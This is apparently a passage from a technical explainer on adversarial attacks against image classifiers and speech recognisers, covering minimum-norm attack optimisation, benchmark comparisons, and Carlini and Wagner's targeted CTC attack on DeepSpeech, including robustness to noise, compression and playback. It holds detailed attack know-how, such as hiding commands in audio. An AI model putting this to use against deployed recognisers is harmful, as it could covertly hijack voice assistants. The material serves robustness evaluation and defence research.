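| Step | δ | Coordinate the penalty acts on next | Max-norm | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.50, −0.49) | first | 0.50 | 0.01 |
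| 1 | (−0.49, −0.52) | second | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 2 | (−0.58, −0.45) | first | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| 3 | (−0.48, −0.45) | first | 0.48 | 0.11 |

The attack succeeds at step 2, but with a max-norm of 0.58, and fails again at step 3. Smaller steps would reduce the swings in this example. But a real input has thousands of coordinates, and many may be close to the maximum at once. The penalty can then lower only one of them at each step, while the task loss changes all of them.

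### A threshold that shrinks

Carlini and Wagner replaced the max-norm with a penalty on every coordinate whose change exceeds a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The search now reduces all the large coordinates together, and any coordinate below τ adds no penalty. (The published formula omits the absolute value, without which large negative changes would also go unpenalized.) The threshold τ starts at 1, the full range of a pixel. If the search finds a solution in which every change is below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again. Otherwise the attack stops and keeps the last successful solution.

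For the small classifier, the threshold takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656, 0.590, 0.531 and 0.478. Ordinary descent on the margin reaches (−0.6, −0.2), which is within the first five thresholds. At 0.590, the penalty starts to push the first coordinate back toward zero, and the task loss moves the second coordinate further from zero to compensate. At 0.531, perturbations such as (−0.531, −0.406) still succeed. At 0.478, no perturbation can succeed, because the margin can't fall below 2 − 4 × 0.478 = 0.09. The attack therefore ends with a max-norm of about 0.53, compared with the true minimum of 0.5. If every search works perfectly, the result is at most about 11% too large, because each step multiplies the threshold by 0.9.

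The attacker starts with a very low constant c and doubles it after each failed attempt, up to a fixed maximum. To save time, each search starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. Attacks on speech recognisers also shrink a limit in stages, but they impose it as a hard cap on the audio samples.

Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with FGSM and the iterative sign method, for which they searched over ε. The table shows the average max-norm of successful attacks with random targets, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the success rate.

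| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking threshold | 0.16, 100% | 0.013, 100% | 0.006, 100% |
| Iterative sign method | 0.19, 100% | 0.014, 100% | 0.01, 99% |
| FGSM | 0.26, 42% | 0.029, 51% | 0.064, 2% |

Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from repeating the step. The shrinking threshold improves on the iterative method by 7% to 40%, but Carlini and Wagner estimate that it takes about ten times as long. When they counted only the easiest target for each CIFAR-10 image, the iterative method found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the shrinking threshold.

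They also write that they could give an ImageNet picture any label they wanted by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255 or about 0.004. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, where the mean change was 0.004. The mean was 0.006 for random targets and 0.01, or about two and a half steps of an 8-bit image, for the least likely target.

### Adapting the budget during the run

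More recent attacks avoid a separate search for each threshold by changing the budget during a single descent. The ℓ2 attack of Rony, Hafemann and colleagues shrinks the budget after a success and expands it after a failure. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes FMN ("fast minimum-norm"), which does the same. FMN shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far.

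Scionis and colleagues applied the same rule to APGD and called the result APGDmin. It sets an initial budget for each image by assuming that the network is linear, which for the max-norm means dividing the margin by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The budget changes by smaller amounts as the search goes on, and the step size scales in proportion to the budget. At the checkpoints, APGDmin halves the step size and returns to the best adversarial example, while ordinary APGD returns to the point with the best loss.

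Suppose an attack on the example with the kink succeeds once the loss reaches zero. The loss starts at 2 and the gradient is (3, 1), so the first budget is 2/4 = 0.5. The loss can't fall below 0.4 within this budget, so the attack fails and the budget expands. The smallest budget that works is 0.633, with the perturbation (−0.633, −0.1). Once the budget passes that value and the attack succeeds, the budget starts to shrink, and it settles close to 0.633 if the descent goes well.

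Restarts also need a different rule when the budget is not fixed. In their ℓ2 attack, Carlini and Wagner drew new starting points from within a ball whose radius was the size of the best perturbation so far. FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), uses half that radius. Each new search then starts closer to the original input than the best adversarial example found so far.

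### Which attacks work best under equal conditions?

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but they use different models, budgets and amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They report more than 800 configurations, although the runs they list add up to 650.

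An attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the model for each image. An ordinary gradient step uses one of each, so this allows about 1,000 steps. The software stops any attack that reaches the limit and keeps the best adversarial example found. Many implementations return only the last one, which may be worse. To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues added a search for the smallest ε at which a fixed-budget attack works on each image.

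Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result known for each image. They first take the smallest perturbation that any attack in the test found for that image. Together these perturbations form the results of an imaginary best attack. Let A be the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, and let A* be the area for the imaginary attack. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the imaginary attack succeeds on every image, and let ρ be the model's accuracy without any attack. With both areas measured up to ε₀, the score is

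(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best result on every image scores 1, shown as 100 in the tables.

For example, the five images from the second section have smallest successful sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. If the model classifies all five correctly without an attack, ρ is 1, ε₀ is 1.3, and the area A* is the average size, 0.66. If another attack finds sizes of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 and 1.6, the last one counts as 1.3 because the curve ends there, so A is 0.72. The score is (1.3 − 0.72)/(1.3 − 0.66), or about 91%.

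The table shows some of the max-norm scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five models. Targeted APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong answer.

| Attack | Optimality score |
|---|---|
| Targeted APGD | 97.6 |
| APGD | 97.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6 |
| Primal-dual attack of Matyasko and Chau | 90.8 |
| APGD as implemented in the ART library | 77.5 |
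| FGSM | 62.9 |
| Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack | 62.5 |
| DeepFool | 46.8 |

The basic iterative method, from 2016, came within about 3 points of the best attack. APGD was designed for a fixed ε, but with the added search over ε it did better than attacks designed to find the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored about the same as FGSM, which seems to contradict their own results. However, it normally runs many long searches to find c, and Cinà and colleagues limited these searches to 2,000 passes in total. Its low score shows that it is inefficient, and it might do much better with more computation.

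Nearly all the top-ranked attacks set the length of each step independently of the size of the gradient, for example by using only the gradient's sign. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. Momentum and more elaborate optimisers were less common among them.

Implementation can matter as much as the algorithm. The ART version of APGD scored 20 points lower than the original on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues found that the ART version uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one, so it runs out of passes before trying the smaller budgets. Restarts help when computation is plentiful, as Mądry and colleagues found, but can worsen results when passes are tightly limited.

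On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 97.0, and the original code scored 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy as its loss while AdvLib used the ratio of logits, but they did not test whether this caused the whole difference. Something else may have contributed, because the two versions performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, and the same change of loss shifted average accuracy by less than 6 points in Croce and Hein's comparison.

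The score also depends on which attacks are compared. If all of them miss a small perturbation, the imaginary best attack misses it too, so an attack that scored 100 might still not have found the true minimum. No attack averaged 100, so each one missed some perturbations that others found.

### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues used this last result to combine attacks. They began with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack raised the average optimality score most per extra pass. They built the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. The combinations use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, so a user can start with the smallest and extend it if the result is unclear.

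For the max-norm, the largest combination contains FMN, the primal-dual attack of Matyasko and Chau, and APGDmin with two losses. It uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for random restarts. Once each attack has had one full run, a new starting point usually helps more than extra steps or a specific target.

Scionis and colleagues compared the combinations with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. Over the whole curve of robust accuracy, the 12,000-pass combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 test models under the max-norm. The average scores were very close, at 99.6 and 99.2. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. This may have lowered its score slightly, because such lines lie above a curve that flattens as it falls.

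At the standard max-norm budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, AutoAttack remained the better choice. The combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models, and left the models' accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. The largest gap was 0.9 points. AutoAttack also needed fewer passes at a single budget, averaging between 192 and 6,691 per image depending on the model. However, the combination covers every budget in one run.

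Which of two defences ranks higher can depend on the max-norm budget ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for ten ImageNet models, every model moved by at least two places in the ranking. Most of the reordering happened below the standard budget, since they saw only one pair of models change places above it.

Increasing the number of passes from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average max-norm score only from 99.3 to 99.6. Scionis and colleagues suggest that max-norm attacks are close to the best this group of methods can do, probably because researchers have worked on this norm the most. They warn that the group, which contains only white-box gradient attacks, can't reliably test defences that obscure the gradient or contain steps without a derivative, whereas AutoAttack includes a random search that needs no gradients.

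## How is the search carried out on a speech recogniser?

A speech recogniser turns a recording of any length into text of any length, so an attacker has no fixed list of answers to choose from. Before 2018, researchers could make neural speech recognisers write wrong words, but had little control over which ones. The best targeted attack, Houdini, worked only for phrases that sounded like the original. Other researchers had made older recognisers that didn't use neural networks transcribe chosen commands, but, according to Qin and colleagues, they had to synthesise new audio.

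Carlini and Wagner altered existing recordings to attack Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech. In one example, a voice says "without the dataset the article is useless", and DeepSpeech transcribes it as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

### From frames to text

DeepSpeech cuts a recording into overlapping frames, 50 for each second of audio. In Carlini and Wagner's released code, each frame covers 512 samples and starts 320 samples after the one before, so a five-second clip of 80,000 samples has about 250 frames. The software measures the energy in different frequency bands, takes logarithms and reduces each frame to 26 numbers. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from frame to frame, takes these numbers as input and outputs a probability for every character at every frame.

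The symbols are the letters, the space and the blank, which marks a frame that adds no character. To turn the sequence of symbols, one per frame, into text, the software merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. If a dot stands for the blank, "aab··b" becomes "abb". Without a blank between them, the two l's in "hello" would merge.

Many sequences of symbols give the same text. Over five frames, "caat·", "c·aat" and "·ccat" all become "cat". Each such sequence is an alignment of the text with the audio.

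### The CTC loss

The attacker needs a number that falls as the chosen transcript becomes more likely. Training a recogniser requires the same kind of number, and developers must compute it without knowing when each letter occurs, because their recordings come with transcripts but no timings. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced one, now known as the CTC loss. It multiplies the frame probabilities along each possible alignment of the transcript with the audio frames, adds up these products, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum.

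Suppose a recording has two frames and the only symbols are a, b and the blank.

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| blank | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The transcript "a" has three alignments: "aa" with probability 0.12, "a·" with 0.24 and "·a" with 0.15. These probabilities add up to 0.51, so the CTC loss for "a" is −log 0.51, or 0.67. For "b", the sum is 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.12, so the loss is 2.12. The transcript "aa" is impossible because it would need a third frame for the blank between the two letters.

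Suppose the attacker wants the transcript "b", and a small change to the audio moves 0.1 of the probability in the first frame from a to b. The probability of "b" rises to 0.19 and its loss falls to 1.66. The most likely transcript is still "a", at 0.42, but the attacker can see from the lower loss that the change helped.

Real recordings have too many alignments to add up one by one. Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, calculates that a 50-character transcript has around 10⁴⁰ alignments with 100 frames, or two seconds of audio. Software instead goes through the frames in order and merges all alignments that have reached the same point in the transcript. The result is still made of sums and products, so it has a gradient.

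The recogniser also has to choose a transcript, and it usually only approximates the most probable one. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, then merges repeats and deletes blanks. In the example, it picks the blank twice and outputs nothing, although an empty transcript has a probability of only 0.30. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and adds up the probabilities of their alignments, so it would find "a". The difference between the two decoding methods matters for the second stage of the attack.

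### An ℓ2 penalty inside a max-norm cap

With the CTC loss as the task loss and y as the chosen transcript, Carlini and Wagner solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, y) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The constraint limits the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, in decibels, so for any one recording it is a max-norm limit. The attack therefore uses two measures of size, an ℓ2 penalty and a max-norm cap. Some later papers mention only one of these. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) leaves out the penalty, and *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) leaves out the cap.

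Carlini and Wagner first considered adding the peak to the sum as a penalty, but a search with that penalty tends to oscillate, for the reason given in the previous section. The squared ℓ2 norm has a gradient of 2δᵢ at sample i, so minimising it reduces the change at every sample in proportion to its size. The limit τ starts high, like the threshold in their image attack, and the attacker lowers it after each success until the search fails.

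The small classifier with margin 2 + 3δ₁ + δ₂ shows how the penalty and the cap interact. With a max-norm cap of 0.7, the smallest successful perturbation in the ℓ2 norm is (−0.6, −0.2), and the cap has no effect. With a cap of 0.55, the first coordinate must shrink in magnitude and the second must grow, giving (−0.55, −0.35). At 0.5 the solution is (−0.5, −0.5), and below that no perturbation succeeds. Lowering the cap from 0.7 to 0.5 thus reduces the peak from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises the ℓ2 norm from 0.63 to 0.71. On a recording, lowering the cap likewise spreads the change over more samples.

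Like cross-entropy, the CTC loss never reaches zero in practice, so minimising it may make the perturbation larger than necessary. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, DeepSpeech output the chosen phrase once the loss fell below 10.

Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 10 and at most 5,000 steps. Adam is close to sign descent, so each step changes a sample by at most about 10 units on the 16-bit scale. They adjusted the whole clip at once, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands built its audio one frame at a time. They also added random noise during the search so that the result would still work after rounding to whole numbers. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card. Running ten at once cut this to a few minutes per example, though each then needed some fine-tuning.

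The code later released for general use differs from the code behind the paper. It starts with a cap of 2,000 units on the perturbation, about 6% of the largest value a sample can take, and checks the transcript every ten steps. After each success it multiplies the cap by 0.8, or lowers it further if the perturbation's peak is already well below the cap. Ten successes bring the cap down to 215 or less. By default this version has no ℓ2 penalty, so it uses the budget form with a shrinking max-norm budget.

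### Distortion in decibels

Carlini and Wagner report the size of a perturbation by comparing its peak with the peak of the recording:

dB(x) = 20 · log₁₀(maxᵢ |xᵢ|)

distortion = dB(δ) − dB(x) = 20 · log₁₀(‖δ‖∞ / ‖x‖∞)

The published formula omits the absolute value, but the released code includes it. The formula needs the absolute value because half the samples in a typical recording are negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm.

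A quieter perturbation has a more negative distortion, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude. At −31 dB, the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the recording's peak, so if the recording peaks at 10,000 units, no sample changes by more than about 282. Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room, and describe the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original. That figure implies a difference of less than 0.1%, which fits the square of the amplitude ratio (0.08%) better than the ratio itself (2.8%).

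The measure depends on only two samples, the loudest in the recording and the loudest in the perturbation, so a single loud click in the recording would make the same perturbation count as quieter. Many later papers instead use the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the whole recording with that of the whole perturbation. The two measures can differ a lot because speech is mostly much quieter than its peak, while a capped perturbation may stay close to its own peak. Suppose the typical amplitude (root mean square) is a tenth of the peak for the speech and half of the peak for the perturbation. A distortion of −31 dB then corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of only 17 dB.

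### How well the attack worked

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech. For each clip they chose ten wrong transcripts at random, leaving out any that the clip was too short to produce. In all 1,000 attacks, the recogniser produced the chosen transcript exactly. The table gives the distortion for these attacks and for several variations.

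| Attack | Distortion | Peak of δ as a share of the peak of x |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, mean | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same attacks, 95% interval | −15 to −45 dB | 18% to 0.6% |
| With the second stage, mean | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| 50 characters per second, mean | −18 dB | 13% |
| Music to a chosen phrase, mean | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

Perturbations vary widely around the average. Relative to the recording, the peak is about 32 times higher at the loud end of the interval than at the quiet end.

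Longer target phrases are harder to produce, and each extra character adds about 0.1 dB of distortion, but longer original phrases make the attack easier. Carlini and Wagner think the two effects roughly cancel, but could not establish this statistically.

DeepSpeech outputs at most one character per frame, which limits it to 50 characters per second. At that rate, every frame has to produce its own character, so the target has only one alignment. The attack still worked, but the perturbation's peak was more than four times the average. An attacker can therefore fit a long text into a short clip. In one demonstration, DeepSpeech transcribed a clip as a ten-word sentence without the perturbation and as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* with it.

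The attack on music used five-second clips of classical pieces, in which the recogniser initially detected no speech. It needed 20,000 steps, four times the usual limit. Making DeepSpeech output no text was much easier. Carlini and Wagner did this by minimising a loss that reaches zero once the blank or the space is the most likely symbol in every frame. They suggest that the ease of silencing speech explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the search can silence the sounds it doesn't need and keep those that fit the target. In a short recording, it has to create new characters.

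### The second stage

The CTC loss keeps falling as the probability of characters that already match the target rises. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech outputs "ABCX", only the last character needs to change, but the search also uses part of the perturbation to make the A more probable. In *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022) tried to change a single sound in a word, and the search likewise kept adjusting the frames that already matched.

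Carlini and Wagner's second stage stops this. It begins with a perturbation that the CTC attack has found and reads off the most likely symbol in each frame. It then fixes this alignment as the target and applies a margin loss to each frame:

loss for frame i = max( (highest probability of any other symbol) − (probability of the target symbol), 0 )

The published formula has the two terms reversed. Suppose the target symbol in one frame is D, with a probability of 0.2, and X has 0.7. The corrected loss is 0.5, so the search raises D's probability. The published loss is zero, so the search has no reason to raise it. If D has 0.9 and X has 0.05, the corrected loss is zero, but the published loss is 0.85, and minimising it would push D's probability back down. The published loss for silence has the same reversal. Carlini and Wagner write these formulas with probabilities but elsewhere call the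 loss "logit-based". The difference could matter, because on images the margin between logits worked far better than the margin between probabilities.

Some characters are also harder to produce than others. With a single constant c, the attacker has to set it high enough for the hardest character, which is too high for the rest. The second stage therefore gives each position in the alignment its own constant:

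minimise ‖δ‖₂² + Σᵢ cᵢ · (loss for frame i) subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) < τ

This lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, which cuts the peak by more than half. The result is only certain to work with greedy decoding. Under beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase, but didn't match it exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. The blank is already the most likely symbol in both frames, so the per-frame loss for an empty transcript is zero, yet beam search outputs "a". The −38 dB result is therefore for an easier task than the −31 dB result, so the two figures are only partly comparable.

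### Why one sign step fails

Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM doesn't work for targeted attacks on DeepSpeech. For one clip, they plotted the CTC loss along the FGSM direction and along the line to an adversarial example that the full search had found. Close to the original recording, the loss fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off, well above the value at which DeepSpeech would output the target phrase. Along the other line, it kept falling. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the preprocessing, which squares amplitudes and takes logarithms, and to the many passes through the recurrent network. Both make the loss nonlinear, so the gradient at the original recording predicts the loss poorly even a short distance away.

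Carlini and Wagner present this as early evidence that audio adversarial examples differ from image ones, which Goodfellow and colleagues had explained by the near-linearity of networks. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because a single step often fails at targeted attacks on images too. In the comparison in the previous section, FGSM reached randomly chosen targets for only 2% of ImageNet pictures. In their slides, Carlini and Wagner also conclude that most results on images hold for audio without much modification.

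FGSM can still cause untargeted errors. Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, used it to make spoken puzzles that people can solve but software can't. They altered 500 recordings and measured DeepSpeech's word error rate, the number of inserted, deleted and replaced words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words. The PGD figures are averages over 81 combinations of step size and number of steps.

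| Attack | Max-norm budget, in 16-bit units | Recordings with an error | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34% | 6.6% |
| FGSM | 250 | 94.8% | 55.7% |
| FGSM | 400 | 98.4% | 67.6% |
| PGD | 250 | 100% | 111.8% |
| PGD | 400 | 100% | 112.2% |

Hossen and Hei count any transcription error as a success, so a third of the recordings would have counted as successes without an attack. Word error rate is a better measure, and by that measure repeated steps do far more damage than one step of the same maximum size. The perturbations are also loud, with signal-to-noise ratios between about 13 and 18 dB, which is acceptable for a puzzle that only has to stay intelligible.

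### Noise, compression and playback

Adding a little random noise to every sample is enough to undo the perturbations in Carlini and Wagner's main experiment. DeepSpeech stops transcribing the chosen phrase, even when the same noise wouldn't change its transcript of an ordinary recording. As with rounding, this happens because the perturbations only just work.

An attacker can make a perturbation robust to noise or compression by including that disturbance in the search. For random noise at −30 dB, Carlini and Wagner optimised the perturbation over many random draws. This raised the distortion by about 10 dB, which makes the peak 3.2 times higher. MP3 compression has no useful derivative, so they used the remedy for shattered gradients from the third section and computed the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. Making the perturbation robust to MP3 raised the distortion by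 about 15 dB, or a factor of 5.6. Starting from the mean of −31 dB, these increases would bring the distortion to about −21 dB for noise and −16 dB for MP3.

None of the examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. In 2018, Hugh Zhang explained in The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* that speakers distort the subtle pattern the attack depends on. The earlier hidden voice commands had survived playback, so Carlini and Wagner expected later attacks would too.

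### What later work changed

The basic method also worked on other recognisers. Markert and colleagues ran it on English and German versions of a newer DeepSpeech, with 1,000 steps per attack. In three of their four main tests, every attack succeeded. When the target was 50% longer than the original, the attack failed on one sentence out of 40 in each language. The German model was usually easier to attack, but its ordinary word error rate was almost twice as high as the English model's, so the difference could be due to the language or the model.

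Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, tested seven newer models on 100 recordings, again with an ℓ2 penalty inside a shrinking max-norm cap. They replaced the CTC loss with cross-entropy for the encoder-decoder models, which write the transcript one piece at a time. LSTMs are recurrent networks like the one in DeepSpeech, while transformers compare all parts of the input with one another. Wav2vec 2.0 is a transformer first trained on speech without transcripts.

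| Model | Success rate | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder-decoder | 66% | 14 dB |
| LSTM with CTC | 91% | 23 dB |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 100% | 37 dB |
| Transformer with CTC | 100% | 40 dB |
| Wav2vec 2.0, three versions | 100% | 32 to 35 dB |

The newer transformers were easier to attack in this way than the older recurrent networks, although they transcribed ordinary speech at least as well. Olivier and Raj could not fully explain this, particularly since the recurrent networks were easier to attack with untargeted PGD.

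Carlini and Wagner left open whether a perturbation made for one recogniser would also fool another. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey, reported that few researchers had tested this for gradient-based attacks and that most of those who had were unsuccessful. Olivier and Raj also found that perturbations did not transfer between most pairs of models, but wav2vec 2.0 was a partial exception. When they transferred perturbations between two versions adapted from the same pretrained network, the word error rate against the attacker's phrase was 48% in one direction and 61% in the other, so the second model output part of the phrase. For the other kinds of model, the rate was at least 85%.

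In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) still use Carlini and Wagner's objective as a standard attack, on models that include OpenAI's Whisper. They ran each recogniser's arithmetic in one 32-bit and two 16-bit number formats. For most models, switching formats barely affected the transcription of ordinary speech, but it made adversarial examples less likely to succeed. Choosing the format at random therefore gives a recogniser some protection. An attacker who knows this can average the loss over all the formats, much as Carlini and Wagner did with random noise.

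Adversarial audio can now fool a recogniser when played through the air, but not reliably. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised perturbations over more than 700 simulated rooms and played the results through a portable speaker to a laptop's microphone. The best perturbation took 11.5 hours to generate and was still audible as noise. In ten playbacks, the recogniser transcribed exactly the chosen phrase four times, with an average word error rate of 9% across all ten.

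## Why does a max-norm limit spread small noise across a whole audio clip?

Qin and colleagues write that Carlini and Wagner's use of the max-norm adds a little perturbation "consistently throughout the audio sample". They state this in one sentence, without a derivation or a measurement. The way each norm combines changes explains most of this effect, but only under certain conditions.

### What a change costs under each norm

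Once one sample has changed by ε, the attacker can change every other sample by up to ε without increasing the max-norm. Under the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, changing each additional sample increases the norm.

The table shows this for a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, with changes of 100 units on the 16-bit scale. That size is realistic, since *WaveGuard* (2021) gives maximum changes of 100 units for Carlini and Wagner's examples and 400 for those of Qin and colleagues.

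| Perturbation | Max-norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample changes by 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 800 samples (0.05 seconds) change by 100 | 100 | 2,828 | 80,000 |
| All 80,000 samples change by 100 | 100 | 28,284 | 8,000,000 |
| One sample changes by 28,284 | 28,284 | 28,284 | 28,284 |

An ℓ2 limit of 28,284 allows faint noise over the whole clip, but it also allows a single sample to jump by 28,284, which is 86% of the largest value a sample can take. A listener would hear that jump as a click. An ℓ1 limit of 8,000,000 allows a burst in which 244 samples, about 15 milliseconds of audio, go from zero to the maximum. A max-norm limit of 100 rules out both the click and the burst but allows the first three perturbations in the table equally.

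### Where the best perturbation puts the noise

Under a max-norm limit, the attacker can change every sample by the full amount allowed, and changing the quieter or less important parts of the clip helps whenever they have some effect on the loss. Suppose that 8,000 of a clip's 80,000 samples have a slope of 1 and the other 72,000 have a slope of 0.1. The sign rule changes every sample by the 100 units allowed. In the linear approximation, the changes to the sensitive samples lower the loss by 800,000, in arbitrary units, and the changes to the rest lower it by 720,000. The less sensitive samples contain 90% of the noise energy (the sum of the squared changes) and supply 47% of the effect.

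An ℓ2 limit would instead make each change proportional to the slope, and an ℓ1 limit would leave all but the sensitive samples unchanged.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) compares how widely such perturbations spread using effective support, which is the squared ℓ1 norm divided by the squared ℓ2 norm. If k coordinates change by the same amount and the others don't change, the effective support is k. The table applies this measure to the example, with the budgets from the third row of the previous table.

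| Limit | Change to each sensitive sample | Change to each other sample | Noise energy in the less sensitive part | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm | 100 | 100 | 90% | 80,000 |
| ℓ2 | 303 | 30 | 8% | about 26,500 |
| ℓ1 | 1,000 if split evenly | 0 | 0% | at most 8,000 |

The ℓ2 perturbation has the same energy as the max-norm one but lowers the loss by 2.64 million instead of 1.52 million. It could achieve the smaller reduction with a third of the energy. Spreading the noise evenly therefore uses energy inefficiently, but a max-norm limit doesn't restrict energy.

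### A tight limit forces more spreading

A max-norm limit lets the attacker spread the noise but doesn't always require it. Suppose the attack succeeds once the loss has fallen by 1.52 million. With a limit of 200 units, the attacker can succeed by changing only the sensitive tenth of the clip by 190 units per sample. With a limit of 100, the attacker must change every sample by the full 100 units.

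Attackers on speech recognisers usually lower the limit until the search fails, which brings them closer to the second case. The limit spreads the noise even when the attack includes an ℓ2 penalty, as Carlini and Wagner's does. Such a penalty favours the perturbation with the least energy among those that reach the required loss. The table shows that perturbation for several limits.

| Max-norm cap | Change to each sensitive sample | Change to each other sample | Noise energy in the less sensitive part |
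|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 174 | 17 | 8% |
| 150 | 150 | 44 | 44% |
| 120 | 120 | 78 | 79% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

At 200 units the cap has no effect, and the noise is concentrated as in a pure ℓ2 attack. As the cap falls, the sensitive samples can contribute less, so the others must contribute more. At the lowest cap that works, the ℓ2 penalty does not affect the result, because only one perturbation succeeds.

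### How distant samples affect the transcript

This argument holds only if samples throughout the clip affect the loss. In an attack on DeepSpeech, they do, partly because every alignment in the CTC loss assigns a symbol to every frame. Even if the target phrase is short, the attacker has to make the remaining frames produce blanks or repeats, or the original words will appear in the transcript.

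Each sample also affects the output at frames other than its own. In Carlini and Wagner's released code, DeepSpeech takes in 19 frames at a time, the current one and nine on each side, which span 6,272 samples, or about 0.39 seconds. A recurrent layer then carries information through the clip in both directions, so the output at one frame can depend on audio several seconds earlier or later.

Backpropagation follows the same route in reverse. At each frame, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by another factor, and the product often shrinks with distance. If each frame reduced the gradient by 10%, a sample 100 frames away (two seconds) would have a gradient 0.00003 times as large. In the ℓ2 example, where the largest change is 303 units, that sample would change by about 0.008 units, which rounds to zero. The sign rule would still change it by 100 units.

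Attention gives the gradient a shorter route. The Lingvo recogniser, which Qin and colleagues attacked, encodes the recording with convolutional and recurrent layers. A decoder then produces each piece of text using a weighted average of the encoded frames. The weights come from a softmax, so in exact arithmetic none of them is zero, and the gradient can reach a distant frame without passing through all the frames in between. A frame with a weight of 0.001 may receive a tiny gradient, but the sign rule discards the gradient's size and keeps only its sign.

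This reach is longer in some models than in others. *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) reports how three recognisers performed when four seconds of silence came before each recording. The table gives word error rates on the cleaner of two test sets.

| Recogniser | Without the silence | With the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-based, the design on which Lingvo is based | 4.9% | 11.9% |
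| RNN-T, which predicts text from the audio and the text so far | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| CTC | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The silence more than doubled the attention model's errors but had no visible effect on the CTC model. Distant audio may therefore matter less in CTC models. But the test used ordinary silence, and an average error rate can stay the same even if the gradient is not zero.

DeepSpeech's preprocessing also makes quiet passages sensitive to small changes, because it takes the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. Suppose a perturbation raises the amplitude of a frame by 100 units. The logarithm of the energy rises by 0.02 if the amplitude was 10,000, by 0.19 if it was 1,000, and by 1.39 if it was 100. The same change therefore alters the features far more in a pause than in loud speech. Whether this changes the transcript depends on the network, but noise in the pauses may help the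 attack.

### Does the Adam optimiser spread the noise?

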